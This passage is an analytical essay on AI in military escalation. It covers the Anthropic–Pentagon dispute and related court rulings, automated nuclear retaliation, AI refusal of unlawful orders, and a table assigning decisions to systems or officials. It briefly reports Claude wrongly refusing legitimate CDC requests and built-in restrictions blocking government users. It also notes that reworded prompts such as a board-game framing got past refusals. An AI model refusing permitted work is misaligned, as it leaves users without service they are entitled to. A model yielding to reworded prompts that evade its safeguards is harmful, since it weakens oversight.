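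In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive refused to allow the company's AI to be used in fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, though the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. In a second statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he said that Anthropic's two exceptions to military use of its AI covered broad areas of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions.

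The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use but would not let a supplier restrict it. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in comments quoted by Breaking Defense that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

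That last claim matters most for escalation. If a commander needs a company's permission during a crisis, an executive could decide whether a military operation goes ahead, much as Elon Musk did near Crimea in 2022. The executive might have good reasons, but would have no public authority and might know little about the operation. The Pentagon is right to reject such an arrangement. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

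A limit agreed before a contract starts is different, because both sides know about it and the military can buy from someone else. The limits at issue between Anthropic and the Pentagon were also only contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. But a company also shapes a model through training, which can stop a task without anyone intervening. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once prevented it from doing what government users asked.

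Company limits are a weak safeguard because a government can change suppliers. Duffy writes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon shortly after Hegseth's decision and claimed to have secured all the safety terms Anthropic wanted and more.

"Any lawful use" is also a loose standard as long as the law barely covers military AI. If Congress wrote the limits into law, the company would not need to set them and the Pentagon could not waive them.

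### Where the lawsuits stand

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. They disagreed.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims about the first designation, which was based on a 2010 law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She pointed out that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here". She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

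On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read the 2018 law at issue as covering a supplier's actions, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge thought the law applied only to deliberate subversion by deception. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supports regulating AI.

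The second designation stands for now, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely.

The rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. A final win for either Anthropic or the Pentagon would neither give companies a say in military operations nor show that Claude is fit to control a weapon.

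### AI systems that retaliate

Some people would let AI make the decision. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own "dead hand", as Schwartz and Horowitz note. They reason that faster and stealthier missiles leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order, so a rival might hope to destroy the leadership before it could respond. In their view, a system that detected the attack and carried out responses chosen in advance would remove that hope.

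The argument addresses the "always" requirement, and it is more careful than its critics sometimes acknowledge, because a president would choose the responses. Unlike the automated threat in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, which helps an aggressor, the proposed system is meant to deter an attack on the United States. The problem is how reliable the system would have to be.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year, without the system, of a nuclear attack meant to kill the leadership, and the system would deter half of those attacks. It would prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If it launched by mistake more often than that, it would cause more nuclear wars than it prevented. NORAD's computers produced three false warnings of a missile attack in the seven months to June 1980. A modern system would be much better, but nobody could show by testing that it would make fewer than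 one mistaken launch in 2,000 years, especially with no real attacks to test it on.

Because its submarines can survive a first strike, the United States also needs a way to get a valid order to them more than it needs a faster decision. In 2019 Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said nuclear command and control was the exception to his enthusiasm for using AI almost everywhere. A country with a small arsenal and no submarines would have a stronger reason to automate, but it would probably also have poorer sensors and so a greater risk of error.

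Plan Furtherance also illustrates the risk of leaving escalation decisions to automated systems. A human commander carrying out the plan in 1968 might have asked why he was about to destroy China, but an automated system would have followed its instructions.

### AI systems that refuse

AI could instead be given the power to refuse some orders. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and one safeguard Torges describes would give machines a similar power. A drone that refused to fire on a marked hospital could prevent a war crime. Similar refusals could stop a coup, or prevent escalation if someone ordered an unlawful attack on another country.

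An AI system that refuses to retaliate can't start a war by itself, but it can leave a ship undefended. An enemy who knows the system's rules for refusing could also exploit them, for example by painting hospital symbols on a missile battery. In 2025 Claude wrongly refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix the problem. A similar refusal by an air-defence system could lead to deaths.

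Copies of one model also lack the variety of human subordinates. If each of 50 officers has an independent 10% chance of refusing an unlawful order, the chance that at least one refuses, and so raises the alarm, is over 99%. If 50 drones instead run the same model, which refuses 90% of unlawful orders, and all respond the same way to a given order, there is a 10% chance that all of them obey, even though each drone is nine times as likely to refuse as an officer. Someone planning a coup could also test different wordings in private until one worked. Touchent's board-game wording got past refusals similarly.

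If the company writes the rules for refusal, the Pentagon's complaint about a veto has some merit. A leader who writes them can remove them before giving an unlawful order. A legislature could instead set the grounds for refusal in law and require an independent inspector to check that the installed software follows them. A refusal could also pause the action and alert a second person with legal authority, who could overrule it on the record. There is time for this review when the order is to bomb a building tomorrow, but not when it is to shoot down a missile within ten seconds, where a false refusal is most dangerous and an unlawful order least likely. The power to refuse should therefore cover planned attacks and exclude defence against incoming missiles.

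### Dividing up the decisions

Which of these candidates decides should depend on the action. A government could consider whether anyone can undo the action, how long the decision can wait, and how likely the action is to involve nuclear forces. The time available determines whether a person can make the decision, while the other two factors determine how senior that person should be and how many people must agree. If an action can't be undone, could involve nuclear forces and leaves no time for a person to decide, the default should be not to take it.

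| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Time available | Nuclear risk | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | No, but it harms nobody if the target is a missile | Seconds | Low | A system, within limits set by a commander |
| Boarding a nuclear-armed rival's ship | No | Usually hours or days | Moderate | The head of government or defence minister |
| Blocking a cyberattack on one's own network | Yes | Seconds | Low | A system or its operator |
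| Counter-attacking a foreign network | Sometimes | Usually days | Unknown until someone identifies the network | A minister, or the head of government if nuclear systems may be involved |
| Using nuclear weapons first | No | Usually days | Certain | The head of government and a second official, with a legislature if time allows |
| Retaliating after a nuclear attack | No | Hours or days, if forces survive | Certain | The head of government or a legal successor |

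Missile interception is the easiest case, because a person would add delay and very little judgement. The commander decides beforehand where the system may fire and at what kind of object, but that permission should not extend to attacking the launcher. Anthropic and the Pentagon could still argue about this case, because Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human in the loop, and a literal reading could include missile defence. The contract should be worded clearly enough that nobody has to settle the question by telephone during an attack.

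Commanders may object to sending the decision to board a ship to the capital, since boarding is a small military operation. The allocation sends it there only if the ship belongs to a nuclear-armed rival. A minister would have had time to check the report about the Chinese ship in 2026. Supporters of pre-delegation would let the regional commander decide, because they think the officer closest to the problem understands it best. That is often true of tactics, but the officer may not know what else the two governments are negotiating. Those who want a legislature to control the use of force would probably accept a minister's decision here, since a parliament can't vote on every boarding.

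The cyber case needs two rows because defence and counter-attack have little in common. Feaver and Geers note that a defender can block harmful code without knowing who sent it. In 2008, when someone got malicious software into US military networks on a flash drive, the Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide. It could do this without being sure who the culprit was, though it would have needed to be sure before retaliating. Feaver and Geers add that a counter-attack takes so much preparation that authorising it in advance would save little time. AI agents have weakened this point because they can now break into systems quickly, but stray agents have also made it harder to know who is responsible. Feaver and Geers allow for rare cases in which evidence would vanish before anyone could consult the chain of command. A minister could approve narrow rules for collecting such evidence without damaging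 anything.

The positions differ most on nuclear use. Defenders of sole authority would remove the second official, because a disagreement or a missed call could weaken deterrence. Supporters of the Lieu and Markey bill would say that a second official is not enough and that only Congress should be able to start a nuclear war. Lowther and McGiffin would object to the last row's assumption that someone with legal authority survives. That assumption leaves some risk on the "always" side, which a government could reduce by training more successors and protecting its communications.

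A launch on warning, before any warhead has landed, falls between the last two rows. I would treat it as first use, because the warning may be false. The defense secretary should already be on the emergency call, so asking for the secretary's agreement as well as the president's might take less than a minute. If the secretary can't be reached, the president would have to wait for evidence of an explosion. The United States can wait, but Pakistan might think it can't, and its generals would then have a reason to reject this part of the allocation even if they accepted the rest.
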